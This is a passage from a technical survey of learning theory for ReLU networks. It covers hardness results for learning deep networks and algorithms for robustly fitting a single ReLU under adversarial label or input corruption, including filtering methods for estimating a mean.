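The large-label argument fails for networks with biases. With t = w·x, the network ReLU(t + 1) − 2·ReLU(t) + ReLU(t − 1) is a hat-shaped function that peaks at 1 when t = 0 and is zero outside [−1, 1]. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, so the threshold Λ√(2K) is about 1.4, and no label exceeds it.

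The learner can still find the direction from other slices. The label is above 0.9 only when |t| < 0.1, which holds for 8% of inputs, and in that slice the second moment along w is about 0.003 instead of 1. The learner can detect this smaller spread too. *The Generative Leap* (2025) proves that conditional second moments are enough for every continuous piecewise linear target, which includes ReLU networks of any depth with biases. If the network stays fixed while d grows, the number of examples needed is proportional to d. The constant depends on the network, so the theorem does not show how the number of examples grows with K or with the number of units.

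Work in 2026 has mainly extended the theory to other input distributions. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis* (2026) replaces the Gaussian with any distribution that looks the same in every direction, but it treats the dimension of the hidden subspace as fixed. *Robust Learning of Multi-Index Models under Logconcave Distributions via Weak Partial Learners* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2026) allows any input distribution with a concave log-density. For functions of a constant number of halfspaces, its algorithm needs poly(d/ε) examples and runs in time poly(d)·2^polylog(1/ε), which grows much more slowly than 2^O(1/ε²) as ε shrinks. Its results are for classifiers and do not cover the real-valued output of a ReLU network.

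## Which deep networks are hard to learn even from clean data

The subspace search of the previous section runs in time polynomial in the input dimension d only if the dimension K of the hidden subspace and the Lipschitz constant Λ stay bounded as d grows. Lower bounds show that we cannot simply drop such conditions. Some networks with two hidden layers, biases and polynomially many units cannot be learned by any efficient SQ algorithm or, under a cryptographic assumption, by any polynomial-time algorithm, even when the inputs are Gaussian and the labels are correct.

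### What a lower bound excludes

The weakest bounds apply to correlational SQ algorithms, which can only query averages of the label y times a function of the input x. Gradient descent on the squared loss is such an algorithm, because the gradient for a model h is 2·E[h∇h] − 2·E[y∇h], where the first term does not involve the labels and the second is an average of y times a function of x. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020) point out in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* that such a bound covers gradient descent on a model of any architecture, including one far larger than the target.

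A general SQ algorithm may average any bounded function of x and y, such as the indicator of a large label. Lower bounds for these algorithms also cover the subspace search and hold without unproved assumptions. Stochastic gradient descent formally falls outside the SQ model because, like Gaussian elimination, it processes individual examples. Goel and colleagues note that an unconditional lower bound for stochastic gradient descent would prove P ≠ NP, because it can in principle simulate every polynomial-time learner.

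Cryptographic bounds cover every polynomial-time algorithm, because a fast learner would also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. A fast algorithm for that problem would invalidate the cryptographic bound but not the SQ bounds.

### Alternating signs around a circle

Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, place 2k weight vectors evenly around a circle and give them output weights of +1 and −1 in turn:

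F(x₁, x₂) = Σ (−1)^m ReLU(x₁ cos(πm/k) + x₂ sin(πm/k)), with m running from 1 to 2k

For k = 4, this is the eight-ReLU function G from the section on one hidden layer. As noted there, all Hermite moments below degree k are zero. The reason is that a polynomial of degree below k consists, on the circle, of waves with fewer than k cycles. Such waves are too slow to match the alternating signs, so the contributions of the plus and minus terms cancel. (The number k has to be even, because for odd k ≥ 3 the terms cancel completely and F is the zero function.)

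To make a hard problem in d dimensions, Diakonikolas and colleagues choose the plane of the circle at random. Two random planes are almost perpendicular, and a unit vector in one has a projection of order 1/√d on the other. Since the lower moments are zero, the correlation between the two planes' targets is at most of order d^(−k/2). For d = 1000 and k = 10, this bound is about 10⁻¹⁵.

A query function can have a noticeable correlation with only a few of these nearly perpendicular targets. For almost every plane, the correct answer to a query is so close to zero that the reply "0" is within the tolerance, and this reply rules out very few planes. A correlational SQ algorithm that reaches a small constant error therefore needs either 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries or a tolerance of d^(−Ω(k)). A query with tolerance τ takes about 1/τ² examples, so a tolerance this small requires d^Ω(k) examples. In the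 example, the required tolerance is about the square root of 10⁻¹⁵, which corresponds to about 10¹⁵ examples.

The known algorithms for sums with both signs also have an exponent of order k, so they are close to the best possible among correlational methods. The bound does not apply to positive sums, whose moments cannot cancel.

Goel and colleagues found a different construction independently. They choose k input coordinates, use one hidden unit for each of the 2^k sign patterns, and set each output weight to the product of the signs in its pattern. For k = 2, the network is

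(|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|)/√2

which is positive when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and negative otherwise. Changing the sign of any chosen coordinate reverses the sign of the output. If two such networks use different sets of k coordinates, some coordinate affects only one of them. Changing its sign reverses the product of the two outputs, so the product averages to exactly zero. With 1000 inputs and k = 10, the network has 1,024 hidden units, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of coordinates. For m hidden units the resulting bound is d^Ω(log m), which is weaker than the bound from the circle because the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the network's size.

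Goel and colleagues extend their bound to all statistical query algorithms when the labels are ±1. They draw each label at random, with a mean that depends on the network's output. Any function of x and a two-valued y can be written as a(x) + y·b(x), so general queries offer no advantage over correlational ones.

### Conditioning on the label

With real-valued labels, general queries can be much more powerful. For example, the subspace search uses the inputs with large labels to find the plane of the circle target, and the exponent of d in its complexity does not grow with k.

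Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, recall a more extreme example. Vempala and Wilmes had shown that an SQ algorithm needs few queries whenever any two functions in the class agree with probability zero. For example, the algorithm can split the list of candidate functions in half and ask how often y equals f(x) for some f in the first half. The answer is 1 if the target is in that half and 0 otherwise, so repeating this finds one target among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in 1,000 queries. Evaluating the queries would take an astronomical amount of time, but SQ lower bounds count only the number of queries and their tolerance. Many researchers therefore expected general SQ lower bounds for real-valued networks to require noisy labels.

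In their 2025 work on multi-index models, Diakonikolas and colleagues identify when conditioning on the label does not help. Let V be a subspace that the learner has already found. Suppose that two conditions hold:

- Among examples with the same label and the same projection onto V, the part of x perpendicular to V has the same moments as a Gaussian up to degree m.
- No function of the projection onto V predicts the label with squared error below τ.

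To reach an error substantially below τ, an SQ algorithm then needs either a query with tolerance d^(−(1−c)m/4) or 2^(d^Ω(c)) queries, for any c between 0 and 1. Answering a query with that tolerance takes about d^((1−c)m/2) examples. The theorem requires the class to contain every rotation of the target, and d to be large compared with K and m. The theorem also applies to clean labels, and its lower bound nearly matches the d^O(m) factor in the subspace search's running time.

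For example, let the label be the sign of x₁x₂x₃. Among inputs with label +1, each coordinate still has mean 0 and second moment 1, and the coordinates are still uncorrelated. The lowest-degree moment that changes is the average of x₁x₂x₃, which rises from 0 to 0.51. For the sign of a product of K coordinates, all moments up to degree K − 1 match those of the full input distribution, and the complexity of learning is d^Ω(K).

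A ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot compute this sign exactly. Since conditional second moments are enough for any fixed ReLU network, the theorem gives no large power of d for it. A hard family of ReLU networks must change as d grows, for example by becoming steeper.

### From a Boolean function to two hidden layers

Chen and colleagues proved the first general SQ lower bound for ReLU networks with clean labels. They start from parity on an unknown subset of d bits. An SQ algorithm with tolerance τ needs on the order of 2^d·τ² queries to distinguish such a parity from random labels. The signs of a Gaussian input z are d independent random bits, so applying a parity f to those signs gives an equally hard problem with Gaussian inputs. But the sign function jumps at zero, and a ReLU network can only approximate the jump with a steep slope.

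Daniely and Vardi had found a way round this in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021). They replace the sign with a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 between −δ and δ. They also use a detector that equals 1 within δ of zero and 0 beyond 2δ. The network is

F(z) = ReLU(f(ramp(z)) − Σ detector(zⱼ))

If a coordinate lies on the ramp, its detector forces the output to zero. If all coordinates are more than 2δ from zero, the ramps give the exact bits and the output is f(sign(z)). With d = 1000 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the second case applies to about 98.4% of inputs.

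Anyone with examples of the Boolean function f can turn them into examples of F without knowing f. Given bits x and label y, they draw d magnitudes from a Gaussian and give each a plus sign where the corresponding bit is 1 and a minus sign where it is 0. This produces a Gaussian input z, which they label ReLU(y − Σ detector(zⱼ)). This label equals F(z) with no noise, so an efficient learner for F would also learn f.

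The ramps and the outer ReLU add two hidden layers to those of f. Parity on bits needs one hidden layer, so the total is three. Chen and colleagues remove one layer by using a property of parity: it depends only on how many of the chosen bits are 1. For each odd count t, they build a one-hidden-layer gadget that is zero if the count differs from t or a detector equals 1. An exact version based on inclusion-exclusion would need about 2^d units. Their shorter version uses d^O(m) units and may fail only if more than m detectors equal 1 at once, which almost never happens if m grows slowly with d and δ is small enough. They then add irrelevant input coordinates until the number of units is polynomial in the number of inputs.

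Any SQ algorithm that learns these networks to a squared error of 1/poly(d) needs more than polynomially many queries, or a tolerance smaller than the inverse of any polynomial. Vempala and Wilmes's method does not apply because two networks in this family agree on a substantial fraction of inputs. The result does not contradict the subspace search, since these networks have biases and their size grows with d. It also does not rule out learning them to a fixed error such as 0.01.

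### Cryptographic versions

A learner can still learn the networks built from parity with Gaussian elimination, by keeping the examples whose labels reveal the parity, converting the inputs to bits and solving for the subset. Chen and colleagues therefore repeat the construction with a problem called Learning with Rounding. The input x and a secret vector w consist of whole numbers from 0 to q − 1. The label is the remainder of w·x after division by q, rounded to one of p levels. With q = 100 and p = 10, a remainder of 37 gives the label 0.4. Rounding removes the exact equations that elimination needs.

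A polynomial-time learner for networks with two hidden layers would solve Learning with Rounding in quasi-polynomial time. The hardness result therefore assumes that Learning with Rounding can't be solved that fast, which is a stronger assumption than the standard ones about lattices. There are proofs that Learning with Rounding is as hard as the better-studied Learning with Errors, but when p and q are polynomial in the length of w, the known proofs only apply if the number of examples is limited relative to q. The hardness result needs the problem to be hard with any polynomial number of examples.

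Letting the learner choose the inputs removes the difficulty for networks with one hidden layer, but not for deeper networks. Chen and colleagues show that no efficient learner can reach a squared error of 1/16 on all networks with six hidden layers, even if it can ask for the label of any input. This result assumes that the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem, a standard basis for encryption, is hard.

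### One hidden layer with a little noise

Li and colleagues proved a cryptographic bound for one hidden layer by adding a small amount of Gaussian noise to the labels. Their target is a triangular wave of period 1, with values between −1/4 and 1/4, applied to γ(w·x) for a single direction w and some γ of at least 2√d. A network with biases can reproduce the wave exactly on any bounded interval, using about two ReLUs per period.

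For d = 1000 and γ = 63, the output goes through about 380 periods as w·x moves from −3 to 3. If the learner tests a direction only 0.6° from w, the wave along that direction has a correlation of less than 0.001 with the target, so there is almost no signal until the guess is nearly correct. The difficulty comes from the Lipschitz constant, which grows like √d, rather than from the size of the hidden subspace, since K = 1.

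The proof starts from Continuous Learning with Errors, in which an algorithm receives Gaussian inputs and has to tell whether the labels are random or equal to the fractional part of γ(w·x) plus a tiny error. Li and colleagues apply the triangular wave to each label and add Gaussian noise. The wave has slope 1 or −1, so it does not magnify the tiny error, and the larger Gaussian noise masks it. If the standard deviation of the tiny error is a millionth of the added noise's, then with 10,000 examples the error changes any test's probability of success by at most 0.004. A learner that predicts even slightly better than a constant can solve the original problem, because no such prediction is possible when the labels are random.

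Such a learner would also give a fast quantum algorithm for estimating the length of the shortest non-zero vector in a lattice to within a polynomial factor. A lattice is the set of all integer combinations of some linearly independent vectors. Li and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the best efficient method for this problem was still the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm of 1982, whose approximation factor is exponential in d.

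The label noise can have any variance of the form 1/poly(d), and an extension covers noise down to about e^(−√d). The proof does not cover noiseless labels. Lattice algorithms can efficiently learn a similar target that uses a cosine instead of ReLUs when the noise is exponentially small, but they fail with larger noise.

### Small random changes to the weights

All these hard networks have carefully chosen weights, so a small random change to the weights might make the networks easier to learn. It does for networks with one hidden layer and Gaussian inputs, which the tensor method of Awasthi and colleagues can learn in polynomial time after such a change. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi show in *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* that this does not extend to deeper networks.

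In this model, an adversary chooses the network, and then independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ shifts every weight and bias. The learner may take time polynomial in 1/τ and the other parameters. The hardness proof covers networks with two hidden layers and a ReLU on the output, which implies hardness for networks with three hidden layers and a linear output.

The proof uses units in the second hidden layer as switches. For almost all inputs, either every switch receives a value of at most −1, or at least one receives a value of 2 or more. If τ is small enough, the noise changes these values by at most 1/2, so the two cases stay separate, with thresholds of −1/2 and 3/2. Random noise of this size also makes the weight matrices well conditioned with high probability. Good conditioning, which helps with one hidden layer, is therefore not enough here.

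The result assumes that local pseudorandom generators exist. For any fixed s > 1, these functions expand n random bits into n^s bits that no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish from random bits. Each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits. Under the same assumption, networks with one hidden layer and perturbed weights are also hard to learn for some non-Gaussian input distributions, even after Gaussian noise has smoothed the inputs.

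### Deep networks that can be learned

Small random changes leave the structure of a hard network intact, but fully random weights do not produce such a structure. *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (2023) shows that, for any fixed error, most constant-depth networks with weights from Xavier initialisation can be learned in polynomial time. This standard scheme draws weights independently, with a variance that depends on the layer widths. The inputs can follow any distribution on the sphere of radius √d, where d is the input dimension. The exponent of d in the running time may grow as the allowed error shrinks, but the running time is quasi-polynomial for some activations similar to the ReLU.

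The proof approximates the random network by a low-degree polynomial, which is possible because the network's output changes slowly with its input. For example, when two Gaussian inputs have correlation 0.9, about 14% of their coordinates differ in sign. For a wide random ReLU network with three hidden layers, the average product of the two outputs is still about 0.92 times their average square. For the parity of 20 signs, written as ±1, this ratio is 0.001. The hard networks built from Boolean functions change as abruptly as parity does.

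How hard a deep network is to learn depends on both its activation function and its depth. With sign functions in place of ReLUs, the value for a wide random network falls to 0.34 after three hidden layers and 0.015 after ten. *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019) proves that the learnability of random sign networks drops exponentially with depth, and its experiments also show a sharp drop.

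Deep targets can also be learnable if the data contains information about the intermediate steps. Suppose the target is the parity of 20 unknown bits out of 1000, and each example also includes the parity of the first of these bits, the first two, and so on. The learner can find the first bit by comparing the first label with every input bit. It can then find each later bit by comparing the change between two successive labels with every input bit, which brings the total to at most 20,000 comparisons. If the examples include only the final parity, there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible subsets, and SQ algorithms fail.

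*Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (January 2026) studies targets with a hierarchy of labels, in which harder labels are simple functions of easier ones, and proves that gradient training one layer at a time can learn them. Ren and colleagues proved a similar result in the same month for random hierarchy models, in which random rules generate the input from its class, level by level. A network can learn the low-level features of these models first because they are correlated with the class. In the parity construction, by contrast, no proper subset of the relevant bits is correlated with the label.

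## Learning a single ReLU from adversarial labels

When the inputs are Gaussian and an adversary controls the labels, an algorithm can learn a single ReLU without a bias to a loss of C·OPT + ε, for a constant C, in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. Here OPT is the smallest expected squared loss of any ReLU on the corrupted labels. Reaching OPT + ε, with C = 1, seems to require time d^poly(1/ε). With clean labels, OPT is zero, so the two goals are the same.

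Even the weaker goal of achieving a constant factor requires some assumption about the inputs. Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2023) recall in *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness* that, under cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves it on every input distribution.

### Why OPT + ε is out of reach

Goel, Karmalkar and Klivans (2019) gave the first evidence of hardness under Gaussian inputs in *Time/Accuracy Tradeoffs for Learning a ReLU with respect to Gaussian Marginals*. They showed that a fast learner would also solve the noisy parity problem, in which each label is the parity of k unknown bits out of d, flipped with some fixed probability. Gaussian elimination fails because of the flips, and the best algorithm they cite takes time about d^(0.8k).

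Goel and colleagues turn the bits into the signs of a Gaussian input, as in the lower bound for two hidden layers, and use 0 and 1 as labels. If the labels were fair coin tosses, the best ReLU would have a loss of 1/2 − 1/(4π) ≈ 0.42. A parity is very slightly easier to fit. When no labels are flipped, a ReLU that weights the k relevant coordinates equally lowers this loss by at least 0.0005 for k = 6 and 0.00001 for k = 10.

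To test whether a coordinate belongs to the parity, one deletes it from every input and runs the learner. If it belongs, the remaining coordinates carry no information about the label, and no ReLU has loss below 0.42. Otherwise, the learner finds a ReLU with slightly lower loss. Repeating this for all d coordinates reveals the parity, provided ε is smaller than the gap between these two losses, which shrinks like 2^(−O(k)) for a parity of k coordinates. So if learning noisy parities takes time d^Ω(k), a learner that reaches OPT + ε needs time d^Ω(log(1/ε)).

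This is more than any polynomial, but later SQ lower bounds are much larger, of the form d^poly(1/ε). Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*, proved a bound of this form for all algorithms, assuming that Learning with Errors takes nearly exponential time. They use a hidden vector s and label x as 1 if x·s, rounded down, is even and −1 if it is odd. Under the assumption, no fast algorithm can distinguish these rapidly alternating labels from coin tosses. But because of its kink, a ReLU with a suitable bias has a correlation of order 1/‖s‖² with the labels, which lowers its loss by about the square of that, or order 1/‖s‖⁴. For ‖s‖ = 10, the gain is of order 1/10,000, and a learner with a smaller ε would distinguish the labels from coin tosses.

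The best known algorithm for OPT + ε also takes time d^poly(1/ε), so the bounds have the same form. The kernel method is consistent with these bounds because its running time grows to 2^O(√d/ε) when inputs have length about √d, as Gaussian inputs do.

### An update that tolerates bad labels

The algorithms for C·OPT + ε start from a guess w and repeatedly subtract a small multiple of the vector

g(w) = E[(ReLU(w·x) − y)x]

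Up to a factor of 2, the gradient of the squared loss is the same average restricted to inputs where w·x > 0. Alphatron makes a similar change by leaving out the slope. The vector g(w) is the gradient of a convex function, the average of ½ReLU(w·x)² − y(w·x), so the iteration cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

Let w* be the weight vector of the best ReLU. Adding and subtracting its output gives

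g(w) = E[(ReLU(w·x) − ReLU(w*·x))x] + E[(ReLU(w*·x) − y)x]

The first term does not depend on the labels. For Gaussian inputs, x and −x are equally likely, and ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, so E[ReLU(w·x)x] = E[(w·x)x]/2 = w/2. The first term is therefore (w − w*)/2, and subtracting it moves w straight towards w*.

Call the second term e. It contains all the adversary's influence and does not depend on w. Its component along a direction u of length one is the average product of ReLU(w*·x) − y, which has mean square OPT, and u·x, which has mean square 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √OPT. So

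g(w) = (w − w*)/2 + e, with ‖e‖ ≤ √OPT

The iteration gets closer to w* as long as the distance is more than 2√OPT, and it stops at w = w* − 2e. The mean squared difference between the outputs of the two ReLUs is then at most half the squared distance, or 2·OPT. Combining this with the loss of w* gives a total loss of at most (1 + √2)²·OPT, or about 5.8·OPT. Using a finite sample adds an error of ε.

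With exactly Gaussian inputs, setting g(w) to zero gives w = 2E[yx], so the learner can compute one average instead of iterating. *Approximation Schemes for ReLU Regression* (Diakonikolas, Goel and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that, for log-concave inputs, w has loss O(OPT) if the average of ReLU(w·x)x matches the average of yx.

The argument also works if the clean target replaces w* and the target's loss on the corrupted labels replaces OPT. In the earlier example, an adversary changes the labels from 0 to 100 on the 1% of inputs where the target's weighted sum is lowest. If v is the target's weight vector, then 2E[yx] is about −4.3v, which points in the opposite direction to v. If the learner first clips the labels to at most 5, 2E[yx] becomes 0.73v, and the error against the clean target is 0.036, or 7% of the target's average squared output. An adversary that changes any 1%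 of the labels to values between 0 and 5 cannot raise this error above about 0.042.

### Which inputs the update needs

For other input distributions, the first term of g(w) need not equal (w − w*)/2. It only has to point towards w* strongly enough:

E[(ReLU(w·x) − ReLU(w*·x))(w·x − w*·x)] ≥ μ‖w − w*‖²

The left side is never negative because the ReLU never decreases. Wang and colleagues call the inequality "sharpness", a term from optimisation theory. Gaussian inputs satisfy it with μ = 1/2. The iteration makes progress until the distance to w* is about √OPT/μ, so C grows like 1/μ². Reducing μ from 0.5 to 0.05 makes C about 100 times larger.

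Wang and colleagues derive sharpness near w* from two properties of the inputs. First, the inputs on which w*·x is clearly positive must vary in every direction. The average of (u·x)² over all inputs, counting it as zero when w*·x < γ‖w*‖, must be at least λ for every unit vector u. For Gaussian inputs and γ = 1, this holds with λ = 0.16. Without such variation, the labels would carry little information about some component of w*. Second, the probability that |u·x| exceeds r must fall slightly faster than 1/r⁴. These conditions allow heavy-tailed inputs and discrete ones, such as random ±1 vectors, which earlier proofs excluded.

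Sharpness also reduces the number of examples needed. Diakonikolas, Goel and colleagues needed about d/ε². Wang and colleagues need about d, up to powers of log(1/ε), if the tails of the input distribution fall exponentially. They need fewer because the noise in the estimate of g(w) shrinks as w approaches w*. If the tails fall only like 1/r⁶, their bound rises to about d/ε.

### From √OPT to a constant factor

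Before the convex approach, Goel and colleagues reached a loss of order OPT^(2/3) by converting the problem into one about halfspaces. Frei, Cao and Gu (2020), in *Agnostic Learning of a Single Neuron with Gradient Descent*, proved that ordinary gradient descent on the squared loss reaches a loss of O(OPT) for strictly increasing activation functions such as the sigmoid. For the ReLU, whose slope is zero on half the line, they proved only O(√OPT). If OPT = 0.0001, then OPT^(2/3) is about 0.002 and √OPT is 0.01.

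Frei and colleagues could not tell whether the weaker bound was due to gradient descent itself or to their proof technique. According to Wang and colleagues, Diakonikolas, Kontonis, Tzamos and Zarifis answered this in 2022 by showing that gradient descent also achieves a constant-factor approximation for a family of continuous distributions that includes the Gaussian.

An improper learner can bring the constant close to 1. The 2020 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues gives an algorithm with loss (1 + τ)·OPT + ε for any constant τ > 0. It first finds a vector w near w*, then splits the inputs into three regions according to w·x. Where w·x is well above zero, the best ReLU is almost always linear, so the algorithm fits a linear function. Where w·x is well below zero, it predicts zero. Between these regions, it fits a polynomial of degree O(1/τ³). The exponent of d in the running time is 1/τ³,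 which is 8 for τ = 1/2 and 1,000 for τ = 0.1. Reaching OPT + ε would require τ to be about ε/OPT, which would raise the exponent to about (OPT/ε)³, so the algorithm does not contradict the hardness results.

Zarifis and colleagues extended the constant-factor guarantee to more general monotone Lipschitz activations by smoothing them. *Agnostically Learning Single-Index Models using Omnipredictors* (2023) covers the case where the learner does not know the activation. *Learning a Single Neuron Robustly to Distributional Shifts and Adversarial Label Noise* (2024) allows arbitrary labels and a different input distribution at test time.

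### Units that are rarely active

The sharpness argument fails for ReLU(w·x + b) when the bias b is strongly negative. With b = −4 and ‖w‖ = 1, the unit is active on about 3 inputs in 100,000, so μ is at most about 0.00003.

*Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals* (Guo and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a one-dimensional example of how an adversary can exploit this. Let the target be ReLU(x − 4), and let the adversary change the label from 0 to 0.0001 at every negative x. This adds 5 × 10⁻⁹ to the target's loss, about 1/600 of its average squared output. Yet the average of yx changes from 0.000032 to −0.000008, so a learner that follows it moves in the wrong direction. The loss depends on the square of each label change, whereas the average of yx depends on the change itself, so tiny changes to many labels can reverse the sign of the average while adding very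 little to the loss.

Guo and Vijayaraghavan's algorithm gets round this in two stages:

1. It keeps only the examples whose label is at least 1/|b| in absolute value and computes the top eigenvector of their second-moment matrix. Here the threshold is 0.25, which removes all the tiny labels. The eigenvector gives a rough direction, as in the subspace search for deeper networks.
2. It refines this direction with gradient-like steps, weighting the examples as if the Gaussian were centred about halfway to the active region, where informative examples are more common.

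The algorithm repeats both stages for a grid of possible values of the bias b and the norm ‖w‖. It achieves error O(OPT) + ε in polynomial time for any bias.

Correlational SQ algorithms cannot guarantee a constant-factor approximation for every bias, because they only average y times a function of x. For a ReLU without a bias, the Hermite terms up to degree 2 make up about 98% of the function's average square. With a bias of b = −4, the terms up to degree 3 make up only 2%. An adversary can remove these terms by changing the labels only slightly, and the learner then finds no signal below degree 4. As b decreases further, the adversary can remove more terms. Gradient descent on the squared loss is also correlational, so it has the same limitation.

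Learning a rarely active unit takes a lot of data even when the labels are clean. With b = −4, only about one example in 30,000 has a non-zero label, so collecting 1,000 such examples takes about 30 million. A learner that can query the label of any input needs to find only one active input, because it can then query points nearby. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2026), in *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries*, turn this idea into an algorithm that also tolerates adversarial labels. It achieves error within a constant factor of the best ReLU's using about d + 1/p queries, up to logarithmic factors, where p is the fraction of inputs on which the best ReLU is active. For d = 1000 and b = −4, d + 1/p is about 33,000.

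### Exact recovery under Massart noise

Under Massart noise, the algorithm of Diakonikolas, Park and Tzamos recovers the target exactly. For Gaussian inputs, it needs about d³/(1 − 2η)² examples, up to logarithmic factors. At η = 0.4, that is 25 times as many as with clean labels.

The algorithm uses absolute errors instead of squared errors. Each example then contributes x or −x to the gradient, so a label that is wrong by a million has no more influence than one that is wrong by 1. Inputs far from the origin could still dominate the gradient, so the algorithm first rescales the data. It applies a linear transformation that spreads the inputs evenly over all directions, then divides each input and its label by the input's length. This division keeps correct labels correct because the ReLU is homogeneous. With enough examples, the correct labels then outweigh the corrupted ones in every direction.

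The absolute error of a ReLU is not convex in its weight vector w, so the learner cannot minimise it directly. Instead, for each guess w, the learner rescales the examples with w·x ≥ 0 and uses them to find a hyperplane that separates w from the target's weight vector. The ellipsoid method uses these hyperplanes to narrow down the possible weight vectors until only the target's is left.

Exact recovery requires every halfspace through the origin to contain a reasonable fraction of the inputs. If some halfspace {x : w·x ≥ 0} were empty, the weight vectors w and 2w would both label every input zero. Diakonikolas, Park and Tzamos suspected that approximate learning is also hard without such conditions. *SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Single Neurons with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) supported this by proving that no efficient statistical query (SQ) algorithm gets within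 a constant factor of the optimal error on arbitrary input distributions, even with η = 1/3.

Karmakar and Mukherjee (2020), in *Provable Training of a ReLU Gate with an Iterative Non-Gradient Algorithm*, study a weaker adversary. It can act on each example only with some probability, and can then shift the label by at most θ. This probability can depend on the input and may exceed 1/2, so most labels may be wrong. Their learner updates only on examples with labels above θ. The clean labels of these examples must be positive and therefore equal the weighted sum of the inputs, which leaves a linear regression problem with bounded errors. The recovered weights are only approximate, and their error grows with θ and the probability of an attack.

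### When the inputs are corrupted too

All these guarantees assume clean inputs. The bound ‖e‖ ≤ √OPT relies on u·x having mean square 1 in every direction, and an adversary who controls inputs can break it. Suppose d = 1000 and the adversary replaces 1% of the examples. Each replacement has a label of 5 and an input of the usual length, about 32, and all these inputs point in the same direction u. These examples add 0.01 × 5 × 32 = 1.6 to the average of yx along u, while the clean examples contribute a vector of length only 1/2 if the target's weight vector has length one. Neither clipping the labels to at most 5 nor checking the length of each input would help, as with the kernel learners.

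Switching to absolute errors does not solve the problem, as the earlier line-fitting example showed. According to *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026), an arbitrarily small fraction of corrupted examples can ruin the fit for convex losses in general when inputs can be outliers.

Recent algorithms that tolerate corrupted inputs mostly learn classifiers. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) handles bounded contamination when the clean inputs are random vectors of ±1, and the 2026 work of Klivans and colleagues also concerns labels of ±1. For a single ReLU with Gaussian inputs, the target's weight vector w equals 2E[yx] on clean data. This identity suggests reducing the learner's task to estimating the mean of yx from a contaminated sample.

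## Filtering out corrupted inputs

Filtering lets a learner estimate an average, such as the mean of yx for a single ReLU, from a sample that contains fake examples. The learner finds a direction in which the data spread out more than clean data could, removes the most extreme points along it, and repeats. The same method, with polynomials in place of directions, gives binary classifiers the best possible error under bounded contamination. It gives a much weaker guarantee for real-valued networks, because the proof for classifiers relies on the labels being ±1.

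### The mean of a Gaussian

Suppose the clean points follow a Gaussian with unknown mean and variance 1 in every direction, and an adversary replaces a fraction η of them. In one dimension, the median is within order η of the true mean, however far away the fake points are. In d dimensions, taking the median of each coordinate separately can give an error that grows like η√d, as Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, so this method does not work when d is large.

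For example, suppose the data are ten million points in 1000 dimensions with true mean zero, and the adversary replaces 1% of them with points very close to (1, 1, …, 1). Each fake point has a typical length, about 31.6, and each of its coordinates is one standard deviation from the mean. But the fake points all lie in nearly the same direction, so they shift the sample mean by 0.01 × 31.6 ≈ 0.32. The coordinate-wise median shifts even more, by 0.40, because each of its 1000 coordinates moves by 0.013.

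The fake points stand out along the direction v = (1, …, 1)/√1000, where they lie at 31.6 while the clean points have standard deviation 1. They raise the variance along v to about 10.9. In a clean sample of this size, chance would raise the variance to only about 1.02 in any direction. The top eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix is therefore close to v, and discarding every point more than 6 from the origin along this eigenvector removes all the fake points and almost no clean ones.

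An adversary cannot shift the mean far without increasing the variance. To shift it by δ along some direction, a fraction η of the points must lie δ/η away on average, which adds at least η·(δ/η)² = δ²/η to the variance. At η = 0.01, a shift of 0.32 adds at least 10, and a shift of 0.05 adds at least 0.25. Diakonikolas and Kane use this to test when to stop filtering. If the sample variance is at most 1 + λ in every direction, the sample mean is within order η√log(1/η) + √(ηλ) of the true mean.

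Usually the learner cannot remove the fake points without losing some clean ones. Suppose the adversary spreads its 100,000 points evenly between 0 and 10 along v, which shifts the mean by 0.05. Discarding everything more than 3 from the centre removes 70,000 fake points and about 27,000 clean ones. The clean points come equally from both sides, so losing them does not bias the mean. The remaining 30,000 fake points shift the mean by only about 0.005. A filter chooses its cut-off by comparing the data with the tail of a clean Gaussian, so it removes more fake points than clean ones.

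Some fake points can't be identified, but they do little harm. For example, if the adversary places its 100,000 points at distance 31.6 in random directions, they look like clean points, but they nearly cancel out, so they shift the mean by only about 0.001.

The final error is of order η√log(1/η) in any dimension, or about 0.02 at η = 0.01. The logarithm appears because an adversary can shift the mean by deletion alone. Removing the top 1% of a Gaussian along one direction lowers the mean by 0.027. Diakonikolas and Kane show that no estimator can improve on this order if all the learner knows about the distribution is its covariance and that its tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. For exact Gaussians the limit is of order η. An estimator called the Tukey median achieves this, but computing the median is NP-hard in general.

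The filter comes from *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016). *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) proved nearly tight bounds on the number of examples the filter needs. It also showed that the filter works for any clean distribution with bounded covariance, although the error then rises to order √η.

### Back to the single ReLU

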